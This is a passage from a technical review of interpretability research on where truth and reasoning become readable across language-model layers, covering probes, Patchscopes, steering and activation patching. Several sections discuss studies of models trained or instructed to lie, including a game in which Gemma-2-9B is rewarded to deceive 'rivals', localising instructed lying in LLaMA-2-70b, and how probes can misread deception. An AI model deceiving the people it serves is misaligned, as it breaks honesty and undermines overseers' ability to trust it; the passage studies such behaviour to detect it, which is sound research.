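Only four of the 18 combinations gave the same layer every time. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, all five splits gave different layers, so the value of 0.18 means very little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranges from 0.44 to 0.91, whereas its peaks in the previous table were between 0.41 and 0.53.

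Part of the difference comes from the probes' inputs. Guo and colleagues used the output of one attention head per layer, selected for its performance on the training data, rather than the residual stream. A head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs only 128 numbers, so a single layer's probe has far fewer inputs than one trained on all 4,096 entries of a hidden state. They also tried averaging residual-stream probes, which performed about as well on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse and roughly 2 points better on HELM in most models. But their 18 comparisons between one layer and all layers use attention heads, so the advantage of averaging could be smaller for full hidden states.

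Averaging can help even if every layer contains the same information, because some of the errors cancel. Let the signal-to-noise ratio be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the spread within each class. If $m$ layers have equal ratios and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies the ratio by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

For 32 layers and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.11. If the scores follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.4 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84, and raising the ratio by 11% increases the AUROC to about 0.86. Guo and colleagues measured increases in the ratio of 3.1% to 26.5%, so strongly correlated layers could produce gains of this size. Their result is evidence against relying on one layer, but it does not show that each layer computes something different about truth.

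Fitting the weights barely improved on the plain average. In theory, the best linear weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the gap between the classes at each layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layers' errors. But for 64 layers, $\Sigma$ has 2,080 distinct entries to estimate. With the full training data, the fitted weights and the plain average differed by at most 0.72 points. With a sixteenth of the data, the fitted weights did worse than the plain average in all 18 cases, by up to 9.2 points.

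In nine of the combinations, Guo and colleagues also compared the average over all layers with the averages over the first and second halves. The average over all layers was best every time, and which half was better depended on the model. The advantage is therefore hard to explain by a signal concentrated in the middle or late layers.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

A probe can learn any property that separates its training labels, and truth may not be the only one. When Long and colleagues told a model to lie, the instructed answer was always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for the instructed answer gives a probe for truth with the same accuracy at every layer. The accuracy peak near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B cannot show whether the hidden states represent truth or the instructed answer.

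They conclude that the factual information survives the instruction and that later layers only change which word the model outputs. This may be right, but they trained separate probes for each instruction. To show that truth has the same representation when the model is honest and when it lies, they would need a single probe that works in both conditions.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game that separates the true answer from the one the rules prescribe. The prompt gives the model a secret bit and specifies whether the person asking for it is an ally or a rival. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

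| Person asking | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing a game well until it lied to rivals on every trial. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change randomly from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next. Jayabahu then trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer. At the last layer, probes for the bit that were trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

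With allies, the bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so the labels do not determine which one the probe learns. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus the AUROC for the other. A score of 0.006 for truth is therefore equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and does not by itself show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

The mixed probes must also use something besides the prescribed answer and the identity of the person asking. No linear function of those two inputs can compute the bit, which equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. However, the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from separating the labels. They may also have detected a copy of the bit, because the prompt states it.

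In the models where the probes trained on allies ended up below chance on rival trials, they had reached an AUROC of 1.000 on those trials at earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROC was 0.000 from layer 18 to layer 21 and 0.056 at the last layer. The mixed probes could still read the truth bit perfectly at the last layer in all ten configurations of the main experiment, which included Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. A researcher who plotted only the Llama curve for the probes trained on allies might therefore wrongly conclude that the truth disappears in the second half of the network.

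Late layers can therefore produce the opposite of the truth without removing the truth from the hidden state. This shows that a late fall in a truth measure can come from how a researcher built the measure. It doesn't test Amin's explanation directly, since all of these models are wider than Pythia-1B.

To rule out copying, Jayabahu also ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, under a rule that sometimes required the larger and sometimes the smaller. In Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes could read a stated bit by layer 4 of 42, a relative depth of 0.10. They stayed at chance on an inferred bit up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, a relative depth of 0.57. In Qwen2.5-14B, they read the inferred bit perfectly from layer 32 of 48, a relative depth of 0.67.

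These depths are approximate, because some of the measured layers were eight apart. The two Gemma results also come from differently trained versions of the model. Jayabahu rewarded one for deceiving rivals and only instructed the other to do so. Still, the gap is far too large to be noise on a flat curve. It suggests that the depth at which truth becomes readable depends on how much computation the model needs to establish it, so a probe on simple facts may be a poor guide to the depth for harder questions.

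### How context and instructions change the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested whether the truth direction stays the same when the prompt includes a relevant document, because the accuracy of separate probes doesn't show this. They instructed a model to either support or refute a statement and saved the hidden state just before its reply. For each statement, they subtracted the state for the false reply from the state for the true one. They did this with and without the document, then measured the angle between the two differences at every layer.

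In all four models tested, the angle between the two directions started near 90 degrees, fell sharply to a minimum, and then stayed level or rose again. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began to fall around layer 9 of 32 and was smallest near layer 15, or 0.47 of the depth. In the smaller models Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, which have 36 layers each, it began to fall at layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25, or 0.56 to 0.69 of the depth. The angle never reached zero, so the two directions remained distinct.

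But the angle doesn't depend on which statements are true. The true reply supports the statement "The city of Lyon is in France" and refutes "The city of Lyon is in Peru". Changing a statement's label would reverse both of its difference vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so random labels would give the same three phases. The angle measures how a document changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not be the same as a change in how the model represents truth.

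Adarsh and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, which do depend on the labels. The accuracy of these probes usually peaked in the middle layers, which is better evidence that truth becomes readable there.

The angles were larger for documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training than for documents that agreed with it. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the angle for contradictory documents kept growing in the late layers. Late hidden states may therefore depend more than middle ones on whether the prompt conflicts with the model's knowledge.

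In the two larger models, a relevant document usually changed the last-layer direction more than random text did, while in the two smaller ones it more often changed the length of the difference vector. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that narrow hidden states leave too little room for separate directions, which resembles Amin's idea of a bottleneck. But their four models come from four families and differ in training as well as width, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

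Instructions to lie also change the hidden states well before the output. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B for simple statements about cities. The instruction to lie changed these states most sharply at layers 10 to 15 (0.31 to 0.47 of the depth), while the instruction to be truthful changed them little compared with a neutral prompt. The changes from the instruction to lie may not be in the truth signal, since the model must also represent the instruction itself.

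Retraining a probe for each prompt can exaggerate such effects. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on ally trials for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one reference instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials. Most of the apparent variation between prompts therefore came from the probes, not the model.

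### Transfer to other examples

A probe that has learned truth should also work on questions of a different kind, but applying a probe unchanged is not always a better measure than training a new one. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on a stated bit to an inferred one, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the inferred bit reached 1.000. A probe that perfectly separates truth from the prescribed answer may therefore have learned something specific to one way of presenting the truth. Probes transferred much better between differently worded versions of the inference task, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards, but all the versions required the same kind of comparison.

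Long and colleagues held out whole topics during training, so their probes could not succeed by memorising particular cities or inventors. They also applied the probes to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to less uniform collections of facts. The probes kept some of their accuracy, but in Gemma-2-9B the ordinary linear probe's accuracy curve across layers became jagged. Bürger and colleagues' method, which allows for negation, gave a steadier curve that levelled off from layer 21. The depth profile depended partly on the kind of probe, even with the same model and statements.

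Other papers report mixed results on whether probes work outside their training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on factual statements can also work on question answering and summarisation in more capable models. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) tested probes on four models after reinforcement learning. According to Jayabahu, the probes' average AUROC outside the training domain was only 0.376. Jayabahu suggests that labels with two possible meanings could produce such scores but doesn't claim they did here.

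Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the high scores could come from features specific to that dataset. On HaluEval-QA, a single measure of how widely the last token's attention was spread in the first layer separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, and attention was more concentrated when the passage supported the answer. A probe might therefore score highly on this dataset by detecting whether the answer matches the passage rather than whether it is true.

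Aiersilan's fourth dataset consists of simple facts such as capital cities and chemical symbols. Aiersilan describes making one true and one false item from each of 78 facts, which gives 156 items, but the dataset contains 400. Some facts must therefore occur more than once, and Aiersilan doesn't mention keeping all the items about one fact on the same side of the split between training and test data. The AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on this dataset may partly reflect memorisation, which a control task would reveal.

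Truth is also hard to separate from likely wording. "The capital of France is Paris" is both true and a very common continuation, so a probe could do well by detecting how expected the last word was. This shortcut is harder to use on TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and the best scores there were lower, at 0.90 to 0.93. But the correct answers may still differ in style from the wrong ones. Ranking the same answers by the probability the model gives them would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the probe adds. Guo and colleagues ruled out statement length as a simpler cue on their three sets of statements, where length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.555.

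They also used TruthfulQA to test whether errors in a model's answer could be predicted from the prompt alone. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan reports a much higher AUROC of 0.914 for judging given answers from the same benchmark. This gap is not surprising, because a probe applied before the model answers can at best detect whether the question is one the model tends to get wrong. Hidden states that separate correct from incorrect answers well may therefore be much less useful for predicting the model's own mistakes.

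## Observational evidence on where reasoning appears

A researcher can label a statement as true or false and then look for that label in the hidden states. Reasoning has no equivalent label because it is a process with intermediate steps, which a model can spread over its layers, over the tokens it generates, or both. Each generated token passes through all the layers again. If a model writes that Mozart was born in Austria before it names Austria's capital, the last layers produce "Austria" and the first layers then receive it as input for the next token. The second reasoning step therefore doesn't have to occur in later layers than the first.

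Researchers measure something narrower than reasoning itself. Some look for the layer where an intermediate answer becomes readable, and others train probes to tell multi-step questions from single-step ones. Others compare models before and after training for reasoning, and still others test whether the changes between layers differ for right and wrong answers.

### Intermediate answers in multi-hop questions

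The clearest timing results come from questions with a known intermediate answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such two-hop queries. For each of six models, they removed queries that the model could answer without the starting entity (here, the song) or without the first relation (here, "performer"), since these need no intermediate step.

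The researchers used Patchscopes to read the hidden states. They copied the hidden state of "Imagine" at one layer into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the copied state contained the bridge entity in a form the model can use. The researchers tried every layer of the second prompt as the destination, generated three continuations for each, and counted the entity as found if any continuation named it. They searched for the final answer in the same way, using the hidden state of the query's last token.

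The table gives the average layer of the first success for queries that the models answered correctly, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Final answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 16.2 (0.51) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 16.9 (0.42) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 13.5 (0.42) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 30.7 (0.38) |
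| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (0.17) | 14.1 (0.44) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (0.14) | 13.5 (0.38) |

On average, the bridge entity appears in an earlier layer than the final answer in every model, but in LLaMA 3 70B the gap is less than 5% of the model's depth. The two averages cover partly different queries, because the method found the bridge entity in 46–75% of cases and the final answer in 71–86%.

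An answer can be readable in a model's layers before it becomes the model's prediction. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the final answer is readable from about layer 17. The MLP outputs favour the predicted token in only two thirds of cases, and in those cases they first do so at around layer 33. This fits the evidence that late layers convert what the model has already computed into a next-token prediction.

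Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail on some queries because the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. The evidence from timing is weak. On average, the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Better support comes from copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. This could correct up to 66% of the failed queries, an upper limit because a query counts as corrected if any pair of layers works.

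With more than two steps, the order can reverse. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps, keeping only those for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each step on its own. The table shows the average first layers they found, before filtering out noisy outputs.

| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
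|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On average, the final answer appears before the first bridge entity only for Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions. The reversal is somewhat more common if later bridge entities count too. On three-hop questions in the same model, the second bridge entity appears at the subject only at layer 7.41, well after the final answer appears at the last token. Liu and colleagues report that reversals become more frequent with more hops when they count individual questions, but GPT-J's averages show no steady trend, perhaps because it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

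In Liu and colleagues' account, early MLPs recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. They conclude that models do not work through the steps one layer group at a time. A simpler possibility is that the model guesses from the wording. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, so the right one could become readable at the last token before the model has worked out anything about the subject. Requiring every step to be correct does not exclude such guesses, whereas Biran and colleagues' filter removes many of them. Liu and colleagues compare the early signal to intuition. An answer readable at layer 4 is therefore poor evidence that the model has finished reasoning by then.

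For two-hop reasoning, newer evidence still favours the sequential account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens to track the probabilities of the bridge entity and the final answer across layers. By layer 5, the bridge entity has a high probability at the token for the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the final answer begins to rise at the token for the second relation.

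### Truthfulness and reasoning probes in one model

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured truthfulness signals as well as reasoning signals in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and repeated the work in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. For truthfulness, they used true and false statements about cities, translations and counterfactuals. For reasoning, they contrasted multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA dataset with single-fact questions from TriviaQA. Each probe used the difference-in-means direction at the last token. They used 5,000 examples per class and held out a fifth of them for validation.

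They projected the hidden states onto the probe direction at each layer and averaged the scores of the positive examples. They then chose the layer where this average rose most steeply, provided that accuracy there was close to its peak. They did not choose by accuracy alone because a layer can carry forward a signal from earlier ones. In Gemma-2-2B, this method selected layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 15 for reasoning, both a little over halfway through the stack, with accuracies of 88.2% and 87.6%.

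The rule addresses a real problem, but its score can rise even when the model separates true and false statements no better. The score is a dot product, so it increases when hidden states get longer, as they tend to do with depth. It also covers only the positive examples, so it would jump if true and false statements both moved by the same amount along the probe direction. Tracking the gap between the two classes, divided by the spread within each, would avoid both problems.

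At layer 15 the average reasoning score was −21.44, and the probe scored every test prompt below zero. Palit and colleagues take this to mean that the probe detects the absence of reasoning. But the classification threshold is midway between the two class averages, so a negative score doesn't by itself show this. For example, if multi-step questions scored −15 and single-step ones −25, a threshold of −20 would separate them perfectly.

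In the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, the layers selected for reasoning and truthfulness were not neighbours. The rule selected layer 9 for reasoning, with 76.5% accuracy, and layer 1 for truthfulness, with 55.2%. Because the truthfulness probe was barely better than chance, it cannot show which layer carries a truthfulness signal.

To find out what each probe depends on, Palit and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which reproduces their outputs from a large set of sparse features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as place names. The researchers held the attention weights and other nonlinear parts fixed so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's score on a prompt. They kept the features that together explained 80% of the effect. These features and the connections between them form an *attribution graph*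 for that score.

They compared the truthfulness and reasoning graphs with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(T,R)=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|T\cup R|}.$$

By the final layers, a prompt had up to roughly 460 features that occurred only in the reasoning graph and 250 that occurred only in the truthfulness graph. The number of shared features stayed below about 40 at every layer. Taking 40 as the shared number gives

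$$J=\frac{40}{40+460+250}=\frac{40}{750}\approx 0.053.$$

This agrees with the finding that the average index stayed below 0.07 for every pair of layers. The unequal sizes of the graphs do not explain the low value, because the index would have been 290/500, or 0.58, if the reasoning graph had contained all 290 truthfulness features.

The overlap was highest when both graphs came from layers up to about 7, or both from about layer 16 onwards. It fell towards zero when one graph came from an early layer and the other from a late one. The chosen layers, 14 and 15, lie between the two regions of higher overlap, so their being adjacent is not evidence that they share features.

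The comparison improves on a raw cosine in two ways. The probes start from differences between classes, which remove the shared component that can keep Amin's cosine high whatever the prompts contain. Researchers can also inspect the features to see what the overlap consists of. But the index gives a feature that dominates both scores the same weight as one that barely matters, and it treats two features with nearly parallel directions as completely different.

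The overlap comparison also lacks a baseline. Palit and colleagues say the overlap is within the low range they found between prompts for the same concept. They also seem to have built each concept's graphs from its own dataset. If so, a statement about a city and a HotpotQA question might share few features whatever the probes measured. Applying both probes to the same prompts and comparing their overlap with that of two unrelated probes would show how much of the separation comes from truth and reasoning.

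Differences between the datasets are a particular concern for the reasoning probe. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-step prompts and no single-fact prompts, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The main text places it at layer 11, while the appendix describes what appears to be the same feature at layer 0. Whichever layer is correct, the probe may partly detect the phrasing of HotpotQA questions, which a model can represent without answering them.

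One feature at layer 9 lowers the reasoning score and raises the truthfulness score. It activates on common English function words, so it probably reflects style rather than a conflict between reasoning and truthfulness. The angle between the two probe directions cannot show whether they conflict either. Palit and colleagues report cosines of at most 0.069 between their concept directions and call the near-orthogonality a property of the model, but they measured it after a procedure that makes the directions orthogonal. The cosine before that procedure would be the useful figure.

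They also compared each probe's graph with a graph for the model's next token. Switching off features found only in the reasoning probe's graph never changed the next token, while switching off those found only in the truthfulness probe's graph changed it in 25% of cases. Switching off the features that the truthfulness probe's graph shared with the next-token graph lowered the truthfulness score by 93% and changed the token in 67% of cases. The truthfulness signal in Gemma-2-2B therefore seems more closely tied to the output than the reasoning signal, although the reasoning result may partly reflect a weak probe.

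### Changes after training for reasoning

Comparing a model with a version trained to reason avoids the need to label prompts as "reasoning". Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. They used the base model and three versions derived from it, one instruction-tuned, one trained to reason, and one distilled by training on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each model 100 questions about the meaning of medical procedure codes and, separately, 100 statements containing the answers, then compared hidden states at the last token.

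The first table shows the average cosine between each descendant and the base model for the same text.

| Model | Text | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Questions | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 |
| Instruction-tuned | Answers | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.958 |
| Reasoning-trained | Questions | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| Reasoning-trained | Answers | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
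| Distilled | Questions | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Distilled | Answers | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.854 |

In every pair of rows, question states moved further from the base model's than answer states did. Zhang and colleagues infer that training changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts mostly unchanged. The difference is small for the reasoning-trained model, however. In the last third of the layers, its question states are about 23 degrees from the base model's and its answer states are about 19 degrees away.

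Response style could also explain this difference. Instruction and reasoning training change how a model responds, which matters more after a question, when the model is about to respond, than after a complete statement. Since late hidden states largely reflect the coming output, training should shift question states more than statement states in the last third of the layers, even if it doesn't change how the model understands the questions.

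The middle third of the layers is harder to explain this way. In all three thirds, the reasoning-trained model's question states are less similar to the base model's than the instruction-tuned model's are. The difference is 0.028 in the middle third, compared with 0.008 in the first and 0.015 in the last. The answer states show nearly the same pattern. This is some evidence that reasoning training has its largest additional effect in the middle layers, but it affects statements as well as questions.

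The second table compares questions with answers inside each model.

| Model | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 | Lowest value (layer 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.276 | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.148 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.310 | 0.161 |
| Distilled | 0.317 | 0.363 | 0.203 | 0.091 |

In the reasoning-trained model, the average cosine similarity between the question and answer states falls from 0.878 at layer 0 to 0.161 at layer 63. Most of this fall happens early, followed by a partial recovery in the middle layers and another decline. Zhang and colleagues describe the states only as starting out similar and then diverging. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the similarity between translations of one question follows a similar course, peaking in the middle layers. The mid-layer rise between question and answer states could therefore come from shared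 subject matter, and it is nearly as large in the instruction-tuned model as in the reasoning-trained one.

Larger changes in the hidden states also did not correspond to larger gains in accuracy. The distilled model's hidden states differed most from the base model's, but it answered only 37.5% of the medical-code questions correctly when asked directly, about the same as the instruction-tuned model (37.9%) and well below the reasoning-trained model (48.2%). These questions test recall of stored facts more than inference.

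Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the released models differ in more than one stage of training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They isolated this effect in a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B. After reinforcement learning on obscure facts, the model could recall 10.1% of a different set of common facts that it had previously failed to produce, compared with 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. But their layer-by-layer analysis does not include these models, so it remains unknown which layers are responsible for the improvement.

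### Following the updates through the stack

All of these methods compare hidden states at particular layers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) instead look at displacements, the updates that each layer adds to a token's residual stream. They collect the displacements for every token and layer from a question with one candidate answer attached. A 50-token text in Llama-3.1-8B gives 1,600 vectors. An LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, reads these vectors in order and predicts whether the candidate answer is correct.

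Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler measures, such as the length of each displacement and the angle between successive ones. These sometimes distinguished right from wrong answers, but not consistently across datasets and models. The LSTM did better. They trained it on one of eight multiple-choice benchmarks at a time and tested it on the others and on a story-completion benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on the benchmarks it wasn't trained on was higher than a middle-layer linear probe's, whichever of the eight was used for training. For example, the LSTM averaged 79.3% when trained on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 70.5% for the probe.

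Part of that lead comes from a surprising result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% there, while the one trained on BoolQ scored 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead over the linear probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2. The LSTM also has 4.76 million parameters and reads every token and layer, so its advantage may not come from using displacements.

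Damirchi and colleagues tested displacements directly and got mixed results. They trained the same LSTM on ordinary hidden states and compared accuracy outside the training benchmark.

| Training benchmark | Linear probe | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

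Displacements were clearly better in one case, clearly worse in another and about equal in the third. They were meant to remove fixed information about the words in a prompt, but they remove only part of it. A token's displacements add up to its last hidden state minus its original embedding, so they still contain any information about the wording that the layers added.

The classifier also does not separate reasoning from truth. Its labels mark whether a candidate answer is correct, and the benchmarks range from science facts to HellaSwag's everyday situations. A correct answer may follow from several steps of inference, a remembered fact or a familiar phrase. In the preprint's abstract, Damirchi and colleagues wrote of "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning, but in the version published in July 2026 they use the somewhat milder "structural patterns".

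Damirchi and colleagues' most useful result on depth comes from restricting what the LSTM reads. After training on ARC-Challenge, it scored 70.4% outside that benchmark when it read all tokens at only the middle layer, no better than the linear probe. It scored 73.7% with all layers at the last token, and 79.3% with all layers and all tokens. After training on ARC-Easy, adding the other tokens to the last one raised the score only from 76.1% to 76.3%. In both cases, reading many layers helped more than reading many tokens at one layer. This is hard to reconcile with reasoning happening in a single layer, but it does not show which layers matter. They leave it to future work to find the token and layer at which the paths of wrong and right answers diverge.

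## Interventions on chosen layers

To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the hidden state at a chosen layer, let the remaining layers run and check whether the answer changes. Probes and similarity curves only describe hidden states from runs without such changes. They cannot show which states affect the answer, because a signal can stay readable in the residual stream long after the last layer that uses it.

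### Steering, patching and removal

For a steering vector added at layer $\ell$, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the new hidden state as

$$h_\ell + a\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\, w,$$

where $w$ is a direction of length 1 and $a$ is the strength. With $a = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as the hidden state. The direction is often a difference in means. The researcher adds it at every token from the end of the prompt onwards and compares the answers with those of the unsteered model.

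The most important control is a random vector, because an unsure model may change its answer after almost any disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model seldom repeated in five more samples, steering raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random vectors. At higher strengths, random vectors also changed unsure answers far more often than confident ones.

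Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at equal levels of side effects. They measure side effects as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

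Researchers also have to check that the steered text still makes sense. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), half of an agent's actions were honest without steering, and the honest share was highest at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, the agent was dishonest less often than at 2.0, but more of its outputs were invalid, so someone counting only lies would have chosen the stronger setting.

*Activation patching* replaces part of the model's internal state instead of adding to it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example one that asks for honest answers and one that asks for lies, and saves the internal values from the honest run. She then runs the lying prompt again and overwrites its values at one layer with the saved ones. If $A$ is the accuracy in each condition, the patch recovers

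$$\frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{lying}}}{A_{\text{honest}} - A_{\text{lying}}}$$

of the difference between the two prompts. Patching the same number of other layers shows whether the location matters. Patching in the opposite direction, from lying to honest, shows whether the same layers can also produce the lie.

Layer removal sets a layer's update to zero, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. The later layers then receive input unlike anything in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Linking a layer to reasoning therefore requires a comparison task with the same answer format but only one reasoning step. If removing the layer lowers scores on both tasks equally, the layer is probably needed for answering in general.

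### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, moved from detecting truthfulness to changing answers in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. They trained a separate probe on the output of each head, using TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers. Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, and a single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

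They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output by a fixed number of standard deviations at every generated token. They tried several directions and tuned the strength for each. The combined score in the table multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness alone.

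| Direction | Truthful answers | Combined score | Multiple choice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 34.7% | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 45.1% | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The difference in means worked best, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text over ten times as much as the random direction. A random direction strong enough to reach a divergence of 0.27 would have been a fairer control. The gain also depends on the task. Truthful answers rose by 13.5 percentage points when the model wrote its own answers, but by only 3.1 when it chose between given answers, as it does in the version of TruthfulQA that Amin uses.

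Probe accuracy helped somewhat in choosing where to steer. When Li and colleagues shifted all the heads instead of the 48 with the highest probe accuracy, the combined score reached only 35.4%. But the selected heads can come from many layers, so the experiment doesn't show which depth matters.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that scores how well each head's output separates truthful from untruthful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads barely overlapped with those that linear probes select. Across the models they tested, steering the heads they chose improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% relative to the earlier method. Part of the gain may come from steering higher-scoring heads more strongly. Their score still measures how well truthfulness can be read from a head's output, though not linearly,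 so the result is evidence against using linear probes to choose heads for steering more than against choosing them by readability in general.

### Patching an instructed lie

The clearest patching result for truth comes from Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true or false. The model was right over 95% of the time with the best prompts for honesty, and often less than 5% of the time with the best prompts for lying.

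They first trained truth probes on individual heads under one prompt and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, some probes still reached about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, a relative depth of 0.29, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%, and the weights of the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly opposite directions. These later probes may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

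They then copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying one, five consecutive layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising accuracy from 2% to 63%. Using 50 statements about science, they next left each head in these layers out of the patch in turn. Only 46 heads, 0.9% of all heads in the model, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching those 46 alone gave the results below.

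| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt, patched from honest | Honest prompt, patched from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
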